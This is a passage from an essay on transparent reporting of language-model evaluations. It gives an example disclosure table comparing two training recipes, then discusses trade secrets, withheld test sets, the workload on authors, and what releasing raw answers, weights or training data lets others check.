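| Prompt | No system prompt; one template for both models, with no solved examples; we tried three templates on 2,000 validation questions and kept the one with the best average for A and B |
| Inference settings | Temperature 0.7, limit of 2,048 tokens, no separate reasoning mode, no tools, sampling seed 5 |
| Test | Dataset version 1.2, test split, all 10,000 questions, each about a different passage |
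| Harness and grader | Harness version 0.9; a program compares the last line of each answer with the key |
| Answers per question | One, with no second attempts |
| Exclusions | None; 14 answers from A and 11 from B reached the token limit and count as wrong |
| Results | A 8,700 right (87.0%), B 8,760 right (87.6%); both right on 8,430, only A on 270, only B on 330, neither on 970 |
| Training data | The same 200 billion tokens for both, without passages that share 13 consecutive words with a test question |
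| Training settings | B differs from A only in how the learning rate changes during training; eight small pilot runs per recipe, compared on the validation questions, determined the other settings |
| Training runs | One completed run per recipe, training seed 17; we stopped an earlier run of B at 30% after a loss spike, lowered its highest learning rate and started again |
| Checkpoint rule | Last checkpoint, decided before training |
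| Computing | 40,000 GPU-hours for each completed run, 12,000 for the stopped run and 3,000 for the pilot runs |
| Error bar | B leads by 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 1.1 (paired comparison); this covers the choice of questions and the random choice of words, but not other prompts or differences in true accuracy between training runs |
| Available to others | Weights, prompts, scoring code and all 20,000 answers; not the training text |

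The four counts in the results row let readers redo the paired comparison without the models. The row on training runs includes a stopped run that the final scores don't reflect. That run used a slightly different recipe, because the team lowered the learning rate afterward. The report should still include it, since anyone who plans to train B at a larger scale would want to know that a slightly higher learning rate caused trouble.

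If the paper has no room for the whole table, it can go in an appendix. The caption beside the scores should still state that each recipe had one training run and that the interval does not include variation from retraining.

### Trade secrets and sensitive tests

Companies have commercial reasons to keep training data and settings private. The EU lets regulators see details that the public can't. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, could examine sensitive details and publish a statement in the developer's report. Readers would then have to trust that body, but they would no longer depend only on the developer's word.

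The objection that disclosure helps competitors doesn't apply to most of the list. Knowing the temperature, token limit, checkpoint rule and what the error bar covers would do little to help a competitor build the model. A competitor might infer something about a company's budget from the number of training runs, but nothing about the method.

Canada's AI Safety Institute recommends withholding test questions that could help someone build a weapon. It also recommends withholding a large share of ordinary test sets, because developers may train on anything public. In place of the questions, it suggests that evaluators describe how they built and checked the dataset, perhaps with made-up examples. Keeping a test secret protects future scores from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking current scores, so the institute sees a role for impartial bodies that keep the questions and run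 the tests. It also asks evaluators to disclose their ties to the developer, which matters more when nobody else can see the questions.

### The burden on authors

Korn and colleagues think strict page limits may lead authors to omit details. One of their respondents called the lack of exact prompts understandable for that reason, "but still disappointing". Baltes and colleagues allow much of the material in a supplement, and McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template. Teams can further reduce the reporting work by having the harness save its settings with every result, which also avoids the problem Kolb had with GPT-5.

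Recording every prompt revision is tedious, and removing personal data from logs can take days. Baltes and colleagues discuss a guideline for human-computer interaction research under which papers report detail about a prompt in proportion to how much it matters to their claims. That seems a sensible compromise for a model with a minor role, such as one that sorts search results, but it should not apply to the model whose score is the main result.

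### Closed models, raw outputs and released weights

A stronger objection is that details of a closed model are useless once the provider withdraws it. Once OpenAI shuts down the first GPT-5 snapshots, for example, nobody outside the company will be able to use Kolb's GPT-5 entry, however precise, to rerun the test on OpenAI's ordinary service. Results from closed models have been hard to reproduce even before withdrawal. Baltes and colleagues cite a study of 85 software engineering papers, 18 of which used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five of the 18 had materials complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results.

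Readers can still use these details to tell whether two studies with conflicting scores tested the same snapshot. The details can also expose a flaw in the method, as the one-token limit does in *TraceLLM*. But they can't replace access to the model, so what others can check depends largely on what a team releases with its report.

| What the team releases | What others can do | What they still can't do |
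|---|---|---|
| Settings for a hosted model | Retest it while the provider offers it | Retest it after withdrawal |
| Raw answers | Grade them again, recompute error bars, look for mistakes in scoring | Try new questions or prompts |
| Weights | Test the same model on new questions, with other prompts and software | See how another training run would turn out |
| Weights, training data and code | Train the recipe again, if they can afford it | |

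Raw answers are the easiest addition, and they remain useful after the model is no longer available. If each of the team's 20,000 answers ran to 500 tokens, they would take up about 40 megabytes together. Kolb's study has only 100 answers. Kolb says the project's repository contains the prompts, scoring code, tables and figures, but doesn't mention the answers. A panel of nurses with access to the four models' answers could grade them again and check whether the grader favoured Claude.

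Timoneda and Vallejo Vera want researchers to release the weights of their final trained models so that others can compare results directly or apply the models to new texts. They cite Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, who repeated the same labelling tasks over several months and found that hosted models varied more between rounds than human coders did, while a Llama model run locally varied less. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the study compared several models with a single pool of coders, which may make people look more consistent than they are. That objection doesn't affect the comparison between local and hosted models.

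Having a model's weights doesn't guarantee identical answers, because software and hardware can still differ, and many university groups lack the equipment to run a large model. Open models also often score lower than the best closed ones. Baltes and colleagues therefore allow closed models but ask researchers to include an open one as a baseline where possible. If others get the same score for the open model, they have more reason to trust the prompts, the harness and the grader, but the only evidence for the closed model's score is still the original team's report and any saved answers.

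Checking a training recipe requires more than the model's weights. For recipe B, others would need the training data, the code and 40,000 GPU-hours for each additional run. Baltes and colleagues reserve the term "open-source" for models whose developers release the code and enough information about the data to build a substantially equivalent model. Many models that people call open come with only the weights, so outsiders can check the score but not the training that produced it.
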